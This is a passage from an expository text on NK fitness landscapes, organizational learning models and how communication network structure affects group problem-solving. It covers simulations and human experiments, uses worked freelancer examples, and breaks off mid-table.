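Here s is the string, f_i is the contribution of choice i, and the sum runs over all N choices. To build a landscape, a researcher chooses which K other choices affect each one, then draws the contributions at random, usually between 0 and 1. A choice and its K partners can take 2^(K+1) combinations, so each choice needs a list of 2^(K+1) contributions. With N = 20 and K = 2, there are 20 lists of eight contributions, and these 160 numbers determine the value of all 1,048,576 possible solutions.

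Two solutions are adjacent if they differ in a single choice. A simulated solver searches the landscape, usually by trying an adjacent solution and moving to it if its value is higher.

If K = 0, the better setting for each choice doesn't depend on the others. The solver can fix the wrong settings in any order and still reach the same peak. With 20 choices and a random start, this takes ten changes on average.

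At the other extreme, K = N − 1, every contribution depends on every choice. Changing any one choice replaces all the contributions with fresh random draws, so the values of adjacent solutions are unrelated. A solution is a local optimum if its value is better than those of the N solutions next to it. Each of these N + 1 values is equally likely to be the best, so the chance is 1/(N + 1). The expected number of local optima among the 2^N solutions is therefore 2^N/(N + 1), as Kauffman and Levin (1987) showed in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*. For N = 20 that is about 49,900.

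No such simple formula covers the values of K in between, but a computer can count the optima on small landscapes. Ochoa, Tomassini and colleagues (2008) did this for N = 16 in *A Study of NK Landscapes' Basins and Local Optima Networks*, starting a search from each of the 65,536 solutions and averaging the counts over 30 random landscapes for each K.

| K (with N = 16) | Local optima | Share of all solutions |
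|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 0.05% |
| 4 | 178 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 890 | 1.4% |
| 12 | 2,254 | 3.4% |
| 15 | 3,868 | 5.9% |

The last count is very close to the formula's 3,855. With two partners per choice, the landscape already has about thirty peaks instead of one.

### A three-choice example

Suppose a freelancer uses N = 3 programs, for mail, calendar and invoices. She can keep each old program (0) or replace it with one from a new suite (1). The new programs work well together but badly with the old ones, so each program's contribution depends on the K = 2 others.

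| Solution | Mail | Calendar | Invoices | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| 010 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| 001 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| 110 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| 101 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 011 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 111 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

She starts with 000, worth 0.5. If she replaces only the mail program, the value falls to 0.4, partly because the new program does poorly alone and partly because the two old ones lose their connection to it. The value also falls if she starts with the calendar or the invoices. So 000 is a local optimum, like the bakery's small oven and counter, and one-step search can never leave it. The best solution, worth 0.9, is three changes away.

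Someone who already has two new programs doesn't have this problem, since replacing the third raises the value from 0.6 to 0.9. From 100, the outcome depends on how the solver searches. If she compares all three possible changes and takes the best, she moves to 110 or 101 and then to 111. If she takes the first improvement she finds, she has a one-in-three chance of going back to 000 and staying there.

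Whether a solution is a local optimum also depends on how many choices the solver can change at once. A freelancer who changes two programs at once can go from 000 to 110, worth 0.6, and then to 111. In the most rugged landscape with 20 choices, allowing steps of up to two changes reduces the expected number of local optima from about 49,900 to about 4,970, according to Kauffman and Levin's formula. But the solver then has to compare each solution with 210 others instead of 20.

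### How far a local search gets

On the most rugged landscapes, searches are short. Kauffman and Levin considered a solver who starts from the worst solution and repeatedly moves to the first better adjacent solution they find. The first step takes the solver about halfway up the ranking on average, so only about half of the adjacent solutions are still better. Each later step roughly halves that number again, so the search ends after about log₂ N steps, where N is the number of choices. That is about four steps for 20 choices and between six and seven for 100. A solver who always takes the best adjacent solution climbs faster and stops after fewer than two steps on average.

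A search from any one starting point can reach only a small fraction of the local optima. With 64 choices, the halving argument gives at most 64 × 32 × 16 × 8 × 4 × 2 routes upward from the worst solution, or about two million, while the landscape has around 2.8 × 10^17 local optima. A group whose members start in different places can therefore reach solutions that no single member could.

The peaks are also low. A solution picked at random averages 0.5. With K = 0, the single peak averages about 0.67, since each contribution is the better of two random draws. A local optimum averages about 0.62 with 20 choices and K = 19, and about 0.57 with 100 choices and K = 99. Kauffman and Levin describe this as a general limit for a wide class of systems, whose reachable optima get closer to the average as the systems become more complex.

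### Firms that search locally

In *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, Levinthal (1997) used such landscapes to study why firms differ and why established firms struggle with change. In his model, a firm's form is a combination of attributes that jointly affect its performance. Firms improve by local search, and competition eliminates weaker firms.

When the landscape has several peaks, a firm's form at its founding has a lasting effect, because the starting point influences which peak the firm finds. Two equally competent firms in the same market can end up with different forms and results. On the freelancer's landscape, a firm that starts at 000 stays there, while one that starts at 110 reaches 111.

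A change in the market alters the heights of the landscape. A loosely coupled firm, whose attributes interact little, can adapt by adjusting one attribute at a time. For a tightly coupled firm, changing any one attribute may make things worse, and in the model such firms failed at high rates after the environment changed. Successful "reorientations" were associated with survival for tightly coupled firms but not for loosely coupled ones, which could adapt locally. On a landscape like the freelancer's, reorienting would mean replacing two or three programs together. A firm that does this without knowing how the new combination will perform can easily end up worse off.

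### Learning too fast from a shared code

Levinthal's firms get stuck because of the landscape. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, modelled an organization that stops improving because its members learn too quickly from a common "organizational code", the procedures, norms and rules that store its knowledge. Members learn from the code, and the code changes to reflect their beliefs.

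The world in his simulation consists of 30 facts, each with the value 1 or −1. Each of 50 members starts with a random belief about each fact, which is 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion). The code starts at 0 on every fact. In every period, a member who disagrees with the code about a fact adopts the code's belief with probability p1, unless the code's belief is 0. The code is updated from the beliefs of members who are right about more facts than it is. If most of these members disagree with the code about a fact, the code keeps its belief with probability (1 − p2)^k and otherwise adopts theirs, where k is the number of them who disagree minus the number who do not. For example, if p2 = 0.5 and four of these members disagree with the code while one agrees, then k = 3 and the code changes with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875.

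Members never check their beliefs against the world and learn only from the code, so the network is a wheel with the code at the hub. The hub in Leavitt's experiment also collected everyone's information, but his students kept their cards. In this model, members who learn from the code lose beliefs that the code might have learned from later.

March ran each setting 80 times and measured the level of knowledge once the members and the code held identical beliefs. Knowledge was higher when members learned more slowly from the code (a lower p1), and highest by far when the members learned slowly and the code learned fast. When the members learned fast, results were better if the code learned more slowly.

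Suppose the code has picked up a false belief about one fact, and a third of the 50 members, about 17, still hold the true one. If members adopt the code's belief with probability p1 = 0.9 each period, each of the 17 has a 0.01 chance of keeping the true belief for two periods, so on average fewer than one is left to correct the code. If p1 is 0.1, that chance is 0.81 and about 14 are left. Slow learners are worse informed for a while, but the code has more time to learn from them.

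For the same average learning rate (p1), organizations that combined fast learners (0.9) with slow ones (0.1) reached more knowledge than organizations whose members all learned at the average rate. After twenty periods, the fast learners had gained from having slow colleagues, but the slow learners had not gained from having fast ones. March pointed out that individuals therefore have no obvious reason to learn slowly, even though the organization needs some slow learners.

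Replacing members had a similar effect. When members learned fast, moderate turnover improved the code. Recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but what they knew overlapped less with the code. Turnover mattered even more when the world was changing. When each fact had a 2 percent chance of reversing in every period, a stable membership gained knowledge at first, then lost it until its beliefs were no better than chance. Replacing an average of a tenth of the members per period kept the code's knowledge at a moderate level.

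March's problem is smooth, because each fact counts separately towards the score, as in an NK landscape with K = 0. If members could test their beliefs one at a time, they would get all 30 right. Fast communication can therefore make a group converge prematurely even on a smooth problem, if its members can copy beliefs but not test them.

The advantage of slow learning also depends on how much the members know at the start. Chanda, Ray and McKelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, rebuilt March's simulation and varied the share of correct beliefs among the members. In March's version, initial beliefs are split evenly among correct, false and neutral. Slow learning gave better results with that start or a better one. Fast learning was better when members started with far more false beliefs, although these organizations ended up with less than half the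 knowledge of those that started with moderate or high knowledge. One possible reason is that when false beliefs are common, the majority view is often wrong even among the better-informed members, so the code improves little by learning from them for longer.

### What the model leaves out

The usual NK solver knows only the value of the current solution and of those next to it. The freelancer would do better because she knows that programs from one suite exchange data, so she can predict that replacing all three will be an improvement without trying the steps in between. *Mendelian explorations* (Marengo, Settepanella and Valente, 2023) discusses a middle case proposed by Levinthal, the "Mendelian executive", who looks for opportunities deliberately but can only search close to the firm's present position. *The Value of Moderate Obsession* describes an alternative model in which firms search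 in a preferred direction, which may or may not be sound. In both cases the outcome depends on the landscape and on the solver's beliefs about it.

Many real problems also have a structure that solvers can learn. Kauffman and Levin treated the landscape with unrelated values as a baseline and noted that most landscapes are correlated, meaning that similar solutions tend to have similar values. Even on landscapes with many peaks, the good solutions may have a lot in common. Ochoa and colleagues cite earlier work, on NK landscapes among others, in which local optima were much closer to the best solution and to each other than random points would be. A solver could therefore compare several good solutions to guess which features to keep, which a one-step searcher does not do.

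How much a solver can learn depends on what she sees after each trial. On the landscape with 20 choices and K = 2, a solver who sees each contribution separately and knows which choices interact sees one entry from each of the 20 lists in every trial. After forty random trials, she will have seen all but about one of the 160 numbers, on average, and can calculate the value of almost any solution without trying it. She learns much less from the same trials if she sees only the total. Researchers who use NK landscapes to compare groups usually show the simulated members only the total.

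NK landscapes also have no flat regions. Ochoa and colleagues note that two adjacent solutions never have exactly the same value, so a solver always knows which is better. With a combination lock, by contrast, every wrong setting is equally bad, so a solver next to the right one has no sign of being close. The "needle" of Hemmatian and colleagues is a problem of this kind.

In the basic model, trials take no time or effort, and their results are exact. A solver with 20 choices who always takes the best single change examines 20 alternatives before each step, or 1,350 if she considers up to three changes at once. Even 20 is too many for a freelancer who needs a week to judge a set of programs. She will try a few changes, perhaps misjudge one, and ask other freelancers what they use. The more time and effort a trial takes, the more she can gain by copying someone who has already done it, and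 the basic model leaves this out.

Models also usually treat the landscape as fixed from outside. In the standard picture described in *Searching, Shaping, and the Quest for Superior Performance*, an external business context determines how profitable each choice is. Real firms can sometimes change that context, for example by persuading customers to want what they already make. Marks et al. (2019), in *How to use Fitness Landscape Models*, argue that the landscapes of evolutionary biology do not directly represent social phenomena but can be a tool for theorizing about them. An NK simulation can therefore show what follows if a problem has many interacting choices and solvers search in a certain way, but separate evidence is needed to establish whether a real problem has an N and a K, and what they are.

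## Why well-connected groups settle too early: the simulation models

When a freelancer asks others which programs they use, her search starts to depend on theirs. Researchers can study this by putting many solvers on the same NK landscape and letting each see what some of the others have found. Lazer and Friedman built such a model in *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* (2005) and published a journal version in 2007.

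Every member starts with a random solution. In each round, members look at the solutions of the people they are linked to. If the best of these is worth more than their own, they copy it in full. Otherwise they flip one choice at random in their own solution and keep the change only if it raises the value. Members therefore explore only when no neighbour is doing better. The main runs had 100 members, N = 20 and K = 5, and Lazer and Friedman averaged the results over 1,000 random landscapes.

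### Three freelancers

The freelancer's table is small enough that we can apply this rule by hand. Keeping all three old programs (000) is worth 0.5, switching to one new program is worth 0.4, switching to two is worth 0.6, and switching to all three is worth 0.9. Suppose Anna has 000, Ben has 001 and Carla has 100, and all three act simultaneously in each round.

If everyone can see everyone, Ben and Carla both see that Anna's solution scores 0.5 and copy it. Anna sees nothing better, tries one change, gets 0.4 and goes back. After one round all three hold 000, and they stay there because no single change improves it.

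Now put them on a line with Carla in the middle, so that Anna and Ben cannot see each other. Carla copies Anna as before. Ben sees only Carla's 0.4, which is no better than his own, so he tries a change. Replacing his mail or calendar program gives him two new programs, worth 0.6, and going back to the old invoice program gives him 000. He has a two-thirds chance of taking the better route. If he does, the rest can go like this:

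| | Anna | Carla | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 000 (0.5) | 100 (0.4) | 001 (0.4) |
| After round 1 | 000 (0.5) | 000 (0.5) | 101 (0.6) |
| After round 2 | 000 (0.5) | 101 (0.6) | 111 (0.9) |
| After round 3 | 101 (0.6) | 111 (0.9) | 111 (0.9) |
| After round 4 | 111 (0.9) | 111 (0.9) | 111 (0.9) |

Ben has only a one-in-three chance of finding 111 in round 2, but if he misses it he keeps 101 and tries again, soon with Carla's help. Once he has reached 0.6, the group will eventually reach 0.9. The group therefore has a two-thirds chance of finding the best solution in the line and no chance in the full network.

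The line does better only because Ben doesn't see Anna. If Anna were in the middle, the other two would both copy her in the first round, and the group would end up with the same result as in the full network.

Cutting all the links makes it even more likely that someone reaches 111, but it lowers the average result. Ben and Carla would each have a two-thirds chance of reaching 111, so at least one of them would get there eight times out of nine. Anna would stay at 0.5 whatever they found. The expected average for the three is 0.5 in the full network, 0.68 with no links and 0.77 on the line.

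### A hundred members

In a fully connected group of 100, nearly everyone copies the best of the 100 random starting solutions in the first round. On a landscape with 20 choices, that solution scores about 0.66 on average, compared with 0.5 for a typical start. Everyone then searches from the same point. Only 20 single changes are possible, so the 100 members will almost certainly try all of them, and in the next round they all copy the best result. From then on, the group behaves like one solver who always makes the best single change, and it stops at the first local optimum it reaches.

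On a line, members can copy at most the better of two neighbours, so the first round brings much less improvement. A solution travels one member per round in each direction, so after sixteen rounds it has reached at most 33 people. Meanwhile, people further along the line are improving other solutions. In Lazer and Friedman's runs, about 13 distinct solutions were still in use on the line at round 16.

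In Lazer and Friedman's simulations, fully connected groups were ahead in the early rounds, and groups connected in a line were ahead at the end. So a group that must stop after a few rounds is better off with everyone connected, even on a rugged problem.

On single-peaked landscapes (K = 0), the two networks did equally well in the long run. With only slight ruggedness (K = 1), the line was already ahead.

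Slow spread and few links are different things, however, and the results for a hub-and-spoke network (the wheel) show which of them matters.

| Network of 100 members | Links | Density | Average path length | Most rounds needed to reach everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 4,950 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Wheel | 99 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Line | 99 | 0.02 | 33.7 | 99 |

The wheel and the line have the same number of links, but Lazer and Friedman found that the wheel behaved almost like the full network. In the first round, the hub copies the best solution on the rim, and in the second, nearly everyone on the rim copies the hub. The people on the rim can't see each other, but this preserves almost no variety because they all watch the same person.

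Lazer and Friedman also ran random networks of different densities and found that long-run performance followed an inverted U, peaking at intermediate densities. Performance was poor at the low end because those networks had split into separate pieces, and a good solution found in one piece never reached the others. The curve therefore doesn't show that a moderate amount of communication is best. The line connects everyone with a density of only 2 percent. If the same number of links were placed at random, about one member in seven would have no contact at all.

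### Group size and the behaviour of the hub

The harm done by a fully connected network also depends on group size. *Influence of network topology on cooperative problem-solving systems* (Fontanari and Rodrigues, 2015) used a rugged landscape with N = 12 and K = 4 that had 52 local optima besides the best solution. It measured the total number of trials a group needed to find the best solution, so doubling a group helped only if it more than halved the search time. Full connection was best for groups of any size on a smooth landscape and for groups of fewer than about ten on the rugged one. On the rugged landscape, groups of 20 to 2,000 in which everyone had more than about 15 contacts did much worse than the same number of people working alone, and loosening the network helped them a great deal. Groups larger than the number of possible solutions (4,096) were again better off fully connected,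 because somebody was probably close to the answer from the start.

The good results for small groups seem to conflict with the three freelancers, probably because members in this model don't reject changes that make things worse. Half the time they flip a choice at random and keep the result, and half the time they copy one choice from their best neighbour. A small group that has gathered around a local optimum can therefore move away from it. In a large group, somebody is nearly always still at the optimum, and the others keep copying that member.

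Centralization followed the same pattern, helping small groups but leading to what Fontanari and Rodrigues call "catastrophic performances" in large groups on the rugged landscape. Reia and Fontanari (2016), in *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes*, examined the hub's behavior. Their groups did best on a rugged landscape when the main hub was only slightly more inclined to copy the others than they were to copy it. They did badly if the hub ignored everyone and searched on its own, or if it copied compulsively.

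### Semi-isolated subgroups

Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, adapted March's model by removing the common code and letting members learn directly from each other. The model has 100 facts about the world. In each round, members identify the contacts who score higher than they do, find the majority belief among those contacts on each fact, and adopt it with probability 0.3. As in March's model, nobody tests a belief against the world.

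The researchers also made the problem more rugged than March's by dividing the facts into 20 blocks of five. A block earns five points if all five beliefs are right and nothing otherwise, so a perfect score is 100.

Each member belonged to a subgroup of seven and started with six links, all or nearly all within that subgroup. The researchers then replaced each link, with probability β, by a random link to another subgroup. At β = 0 the subgroups were almost isolated, and at β = 1 the whole network was random.

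Scores were highest at around β = 0.1, where about a tenth of the links cross between subgroups, and they declined gradually as β rose towards 1. They were also lower at β = 0. A complete network, with everyone linked to everyone, averaged only about 36.7. When the researchers cut the subgroups off from each other altogether, the average was close to zero. (The paper is inconsistent about the size of the organization, giving 280 members in the text and 1,000 in the appendix. Only the first divides evenly into sevens.)

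Isolated subgroups do badly here because new members know so little. Each starting belief has a one in three chance of being right, so a block of five has a one in 243 chance of being completely right. In more than half of all subgroups of seven, no member starts with a complete block. All seven then score zero, so nobody has a better colleague to learn from or ever changes their mind. A few links to other subgroups bring in someone with a complete block, while most of the organization continues to hold different beliefs.

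This differs from the result for the line, where a group did well in the long run even though news took up to 99 rounds to cross it. People on the line can also try changes of their own, so a section of the line can improve even when no news reaches it. In Fang and colleagues' model, members can only recombine what others already believe, so a subgroup that has come to agree can learn only from outside. How much isolation is good for a group therefore depends on whether its members can discover anything on their own.

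*Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design*, the version published in 2010, adds that moderate linking remained best when the researchers varied the problem's complexity, the rate of environmental change and staff turnover. Fang and colleagues see a parallel with the biologist Sewall Wright's argument that a species can cross from a lower peak to a higher one if it consists of many small, partly separate populations.

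### When the links carry evidence

Members of these models copy solutions or beliefs without knowing why they are good. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman found a similar effect among more careful agents, simulated scientists who never copy anyone. They share only their experimental results and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

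In his example, four medical researchers are choosing between an old treatment and a new one that may be better or worse. The old treatment is so well understood that using it teaches them nothing about which to choose. Each researcher works on whichever treatment seems better. The new one is better, but both researchers who try it get a disappointing result. Each such result has probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. All four researchers hear about both results.

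| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | Treatment tried | Belief after both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | old | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | old | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | new | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | new | 0.46 |

Each disappointing result multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. After two, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, everybody is below 0.5, so nobody tries the new treatment again and no new evidence can correct the mistake. If D had seen only her own result, she would be at about 0.56 and would have run another experiment.

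In Zollman's simulations, researchers started with random beliefs, and a run ended when all were using the old treatment or all were more than 99.99 percent sure of the new one. He compared a ring, a complete network, and a ring with one member connected to everyone. He calls the last one a wheel, but unlike Leavitt's wheel, it also has links along the rim. For every group size he tried, the ring found the better treatment most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network reached a correct consensus fastest.

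He also ran every possible network of three to six researchers, 10,000 times each. Among the networks of six, density predicted success better than any other common measure, and less dense groups were more reliable. Four of the five most reliable networks were trees. How unequally the links were distributed made no difference, so the extra-connected member seems to do harm by adding links, not by being central. In the NK models, the central position seems to matter more, since Lazer and Friedman's wheel did badly with very few links. There, a solution copied from the hub replaces the copier's own, whereas in his model a report from a central colleague only shifts a scientist's beliefs.

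### How hard the problem has to be

Zollman wrote that the three networks ranked in the same order whatever the settings. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) checked this by rerunning his model with many more settings, at least 10,000 times each. They found that the sparse network's advantage was too small to detect under most settings, but they never found it reversed.

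In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent, and each researcher treated 1,000 patients per round. Because the difference is so small, about 46 percent of 1,000-patient batches on the new treatment produce fewer than 500 successes and so count as evidence against it. That share would fall to about 25 percent if the new treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and to about 5 percent if it worked 52.5 percent of the time.

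In groups of ten, the ring's advantage over the complete network was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and it had disappeared at 52.5 percent. Smaller batches of patients made the advantage larger, because a short run of results is more likely to mislead. More researchers made it smaller, because together they collect more evidence. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original treatments, complete networks found the right answer in 99.12 percent of runs and rings did in every run. But the complete networks needed 20 rounds on average and the rings 1,977, a delay most communities would not accept for so small a gain in accuracy.

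Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse communication helps only when learning is already difficult, with few researchers, small batches and theories that perform almost equally well. They add that we don't know which real scientific communities are like this, and that their results should make us somewhat less confident that the effect matters in practice. Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Question Difficulty, Epistemic Success, and Convergence*, also found that a network's effect on accuracy and on the speed of agreement depends on the question being studied.

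This criticism applies less directly to the NK results. In Zollman's model, noise is the only obstacle, so more data always helps in the end. In Lazer and Friedman's model, members see exact values, and a fully connected group stuck on a local optimum would learn nothing from trying the same 20 changes again. But a similar caution applies, since the NK effect also disappears when the problem is easy (K = 0).

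In these models, a group also can't change its answer once everyone agrees. The freelancers refuse any change that makes things worse, members of the subgroups can only copy, and the scientists learn nothing from using the old treatment. A 2016 model by Kummerfeld and Zollman relaxed this by letting scientists sometimes try the option they thought was worse. Rosenstock and colleagues reran it with groups of eight. The ring still did better when scientists tried that option 5 percent of the time, but the complete network did better at 35 percent. Both differences shrank when the better option had a larger advantage.

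A group that stops exploring too soon may be able to keep its links and change its members' habits instead. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest having more stubborn or more curious researchers, or requiring more data before they drop a theory, so that everyone can still use all the evidence. But stubbornness can prevent agreement in a sparse network. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that either limited information or extreme initial beliefs could keep a community exploring for long enough, but that a community with both went on disagreeing indefinitely.

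## Experiments with people searching in networks

Lazer and Friedman's simulated agents follow a fixed rule for when to copy and when to explore, but real people may copy part of a solution, ignore a better neighbour, or try something very different. Since 2008, several teams have put people into networks and had them search for solutions to problems, and not all found that slower networks perform better.

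### Guessing numbers

In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) asked people to guess numbers. A hidden rule gave each guess a score, and participants also saw the guesses and scores of their neighbours in the network. The rule works as a one-dimensional landscape. In the easiest version, scores rose steadily towards a single best number. Another version had several peaks, and in a needle version only guesses close to the best number scored well.

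The researchers measured how quickly groups found the best number and converged on it. With a single peak, groups were fastest when everyone saw everyone's guesses. With several peaks, a small-world network (mostly local links with a few shortcuts) was fastest. In general, networks with cliques of near neighbours did better on problems that benefit from broad exploration, of which a needle is an extreme case, while networks with more long-range links did better on problems that need less exploration.

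In one of the experiments, two answers were equally good, yet members of a group still tended to end up on similar numbers. This did not hurt their performance, but when one answer is better than the other, a group that narrows its search this way can easily miss the better one.

These results fit the simulations fairly well. Fast communication worked better on the smooth problem and slower communication worked better on the rugged one, although small-world networks have shorter paths than a line or a ring.

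### Drilling for oil

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, got a different result from 256 games played over the web. Sixteen players in each game searched a desert map for hidden oil fields. In each of the fifteen rounds, every player chose a spot by its coordinates and earned its value. Players could see the choices and earnings of their three contacts. The payoffs on the map formed one highest peak and several lower ones, and Mason and Watts designed the map to have the features thought to favour slow networks.

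They compared eight networks in which every player had exactly three contacts, so each network had 24 of the 120 possible links and every player had the same amount to read. Only the arrangement of the links differed. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) reused the networks in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* and calculated that their average path lengths ranged from 2.20 to 3.87.

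Groups did better on average than people searching alone, because good solutions could spread. Groups whose networks had shorter paths earned more. Mason and Watts concluded that "efficient networks perform unambiguously better than inefficient networks" (quoted in Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025, *Copy or collaborate?*).

The evidence is a little weaker than "unambiguously" suggests. He and colleagues reanalysed 232 of the games, from 29 sessions in which a group of sixteen played once on each network. Each extra step of average path length was associated with 4.65 fewer points per player per round, or about 7.8 points between the two extreme networks. If we count every game as a separate observation, a slope this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time (p = 0.010). But path length differs only between networks, and there were only eight. Averaging the games on each network first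 left the slope unchanged but raised its p-value to 0.082, above the usual 0.05 threshold. So we can be fairly confident that players earned more on some of these eight networks than on others, but less confident that path length was the reason.

Clustering, or how closely a player's contacts are linked to each other, is another possible explanation. When everyone has three contacts, short paths and low clustering tend to go together, because a link between two of a player's contacts uses up a link that could have led to someone new. In these 16-player networks, each of a player's three contacts has at most two further contacts, so at most six players are two steps away and the other six are at least three steps away. The average path length is therefore at least (3 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 6 × 3)/15 = 2.2. The fastest of the eight networks reaches this minimum, which is possible only if it contains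 no triangles.

### Why the players did not behave like the model

Mason and Watts attributed the difference between their results and the simulations to how players chose between copying and exploring. These choices depended on the network, strategic considerations, and how much more the best peak was worth than the others. According to a summary by He and colleagues, people copied their neighbours only partially and noisily, which kept enough variety in the group for fast communication to remain an advantage.

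In the 232 games, players copied a neighbour only 54% of the time after the first round, where copying meant choosing a spot within three grid cells of one that a neighbour had chosen in the previous round. Even this figure is probably too high, since it includes players who stayed at a spot of their own that a neighbour was also using. The average distance between two players' choices fell from 43 cells in the first round to 10 in the last. In Lazer and Friedman's fully connected groups, it would have dropped to almost zero within a few rounds.

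On a map, inexact copying is also a form of local search. Nearby spots tend to have similar values, so a player who drills two cells away from a neighbour's good well gets most of the benefit of copying and also learns about a new spot. In an NK landscape, copying reproduces the whole solution exactly, so the group learns nothing new from it.

Players have an incentive to let others explore, because the explorer gives up points while everyone watching gains information. Suppose a player knows a well worth 60 points and expects about 30 from an unknown spot. Trying the unknown spot means an expected loss of about 30 points that round, while three neighbours see the result without giving up any points. The incentive grows towards the end of the game, when fewer rounds are left in which to use a discovery.

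Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) point out in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* that Mason and Watts's players explored more in efficient networks than in inefficient ones. In the simulations, the opposite happens.

Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, attribute the extra exploration to lower clustering. People are more willing to adopt a solution when several of their contacts already use it. In a clique, a player's contacts can all see each other, so they may well have settled on the same spot and appear to the player to agree. In a network without triangles, a player's three contacts are not linked to each other and are more likely to be drilling in different places. On this reading, Mason and Watts's result no longer conflicts with Lazer and Friedman's, because higher clustering went with less exploration in both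 studies. In Lazer and Friedman's simulation, the fully connected network has the highest clustering possible and the line has none.

Clustering can't be the whole explanation, though. Lazer and Friedman's wheel has no triangles, yet it behaved almost like the full network because of its hub. Every player in Mason and Watts's networks had three contacts, so there were no hubs, and we can't tell from their experiment how people would behave around a hub.

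### Competitions that ruled out worse solutions

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran an experiment much closer to the simulation. They recruited 180 people with some training in statistics and had them compete to predict outcomes from data, for up to $10 each. In one competition, they predicted a large company's weekly sales by choosing which of 14 variables to include in a statistical model, giving 16,384 (2^14) possible solutions. The variables were correlated and interacted with each other, which made the landscape rugged.

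Each of the eight trials used a new problem and two groups, making sixteen competitions. The groups had ten members in seven of the trials and twenty in the last. In each trial, one group was fully connected and the other formed a lattice, a ring in which members saw only the nearest two people on either side. Both groups started with the same set of solutions. A leader board showed each member of the fully connected group only the top four solutions, so members of both groups could see four solutions.

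In each of fifteen rounds, members either added or removed one variable or copied another member's whole model. If a change made the prediction worse, they were notified and returned to their previous solution. Lazer and Friedman's model uses nearly the same rule, and the result matched their prediction. After the first round, the average solution in the fully connected groups was 69% better than in the lattices. By the end, the lattices were ahead in all eight trials on both the best solution found and the average solution. Their best solutions were 20% better on average. Four of the eight lattices and none of the fully connected groups found the best possible model.

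The researchers obtained a two-sided p-value of about 0.008 on both measures, which is the smallest their test can produce with eight pairs of groups (2 × (1/2)^8). The p-value reflects how consistent the result was across trials and doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

Members of the two networks explored equally often (p = 0.95), but members of the lattices started from more varied solutions and found 36% more distinct ones. In the fully connected groups, 64% of members copied the best available solution in the first round, so most of the group held the same solution. With only 14 single changes to try from there, they would soon repeat each other.

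The cause of this result is uncertain for two reasons. First, the networks differed in much more than path length. In a group of ten, the full network has 45 links and a clustering of 1, while the lattice has 20 links and a clustering of 0.5. Second, the leader board showed members of a full network the four best solutions in the whole group, while members of a lattice saw four solutions that could be good or bad. Showing everyone the same few top solutions makes a group converge more strongly than letting everyone look around, so the experiment is a better test of leader boards than of fully open communication.

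The other plausible reason for the difference from Mason and Watts is the rule against adopting worse solutions, though nobody has isolated its effect by changing the rule and keeping everything else the same. Mason and Watts's players could drill anywhere, including in places they expected to be worse for a round or two. Brackbill and Centola wanted to study situations where people face strong pressure to improve at every step, such as fields whose established practices discourage experiments, and they attribute earlier conflicting results to experiments that relaxed parts of the model. They also ran simulations in which members sometimes moved at random to worse solutions, and the lattice still did better. However, random moves differ from deliberate gambles, and they didn't run any human groups without the rule.

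### Combining inventions

In all these experiments, a participant who copies a solution gives up their own. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, instead studied a problem in which old solutions can serve as ingredients for new ones. Participants combined plants into virtual remedies, which they could improve along two separate lines. The most advanced remedies required products from both lines.

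Derex and Boyd compared fully connected and partly connected groups of the same size as they developed remedies. In the fully connected groups, people learned from whoever was most successful, and the variety of remedies fell sharply. The partly connected groups produced more varied remedies, and some developed complex ones that no fully connected group found.

If one line of remedies gets ahead early and everyone can see it, everyone has good reason to switch to it, and the group stops developing the other line. The group can then improve the leading remedy but has nothing to combine it with. When the group is partly divided, a few people keep working on the other line because they haven't heard about the first. Complete isolation would not work either, because people need some contact later to combine the products of the two lines. The result resembles Fang and colleagues' simulation, in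 which semi-isolated subgroups outperformed both isolated and fully connected ones, and in both cases the group has to keep several partial solutions long enough for someone to combine them.

### Gathering clues and forming theories

Shore and colleagues used a task that mixes pooling and parallel search. Sixteen people had 25 minutes to work out who would carry out a terrorist attack, what the target was, where it would happen and when. Each started with two clues and could search a set of 69 to 83 by keyword once a minute. Answering each question took between two and ten clues, and some clues were useless or misleading. People could pass clues to their contacts with comments attached, register answers, and look at their contacts' registered answers. For each question, they earned 15 cents for every minute their registered answer was correct, but nobody told them whether it was.

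The researchers ran 51 games on four networks. In the "caveman" network, four cliques of four people had a few links between them. The "hierarchy" also had four cliques, arranged under a central one. In the "rewired caveman", shortcuts replaced some of the links inside cliques. In the ring, everyone had two contacts. The estimates below are for a group playing its first game on the first set of clues.

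| | Caveman | Hierarchy | Rewired caveman | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of contacts | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2 |
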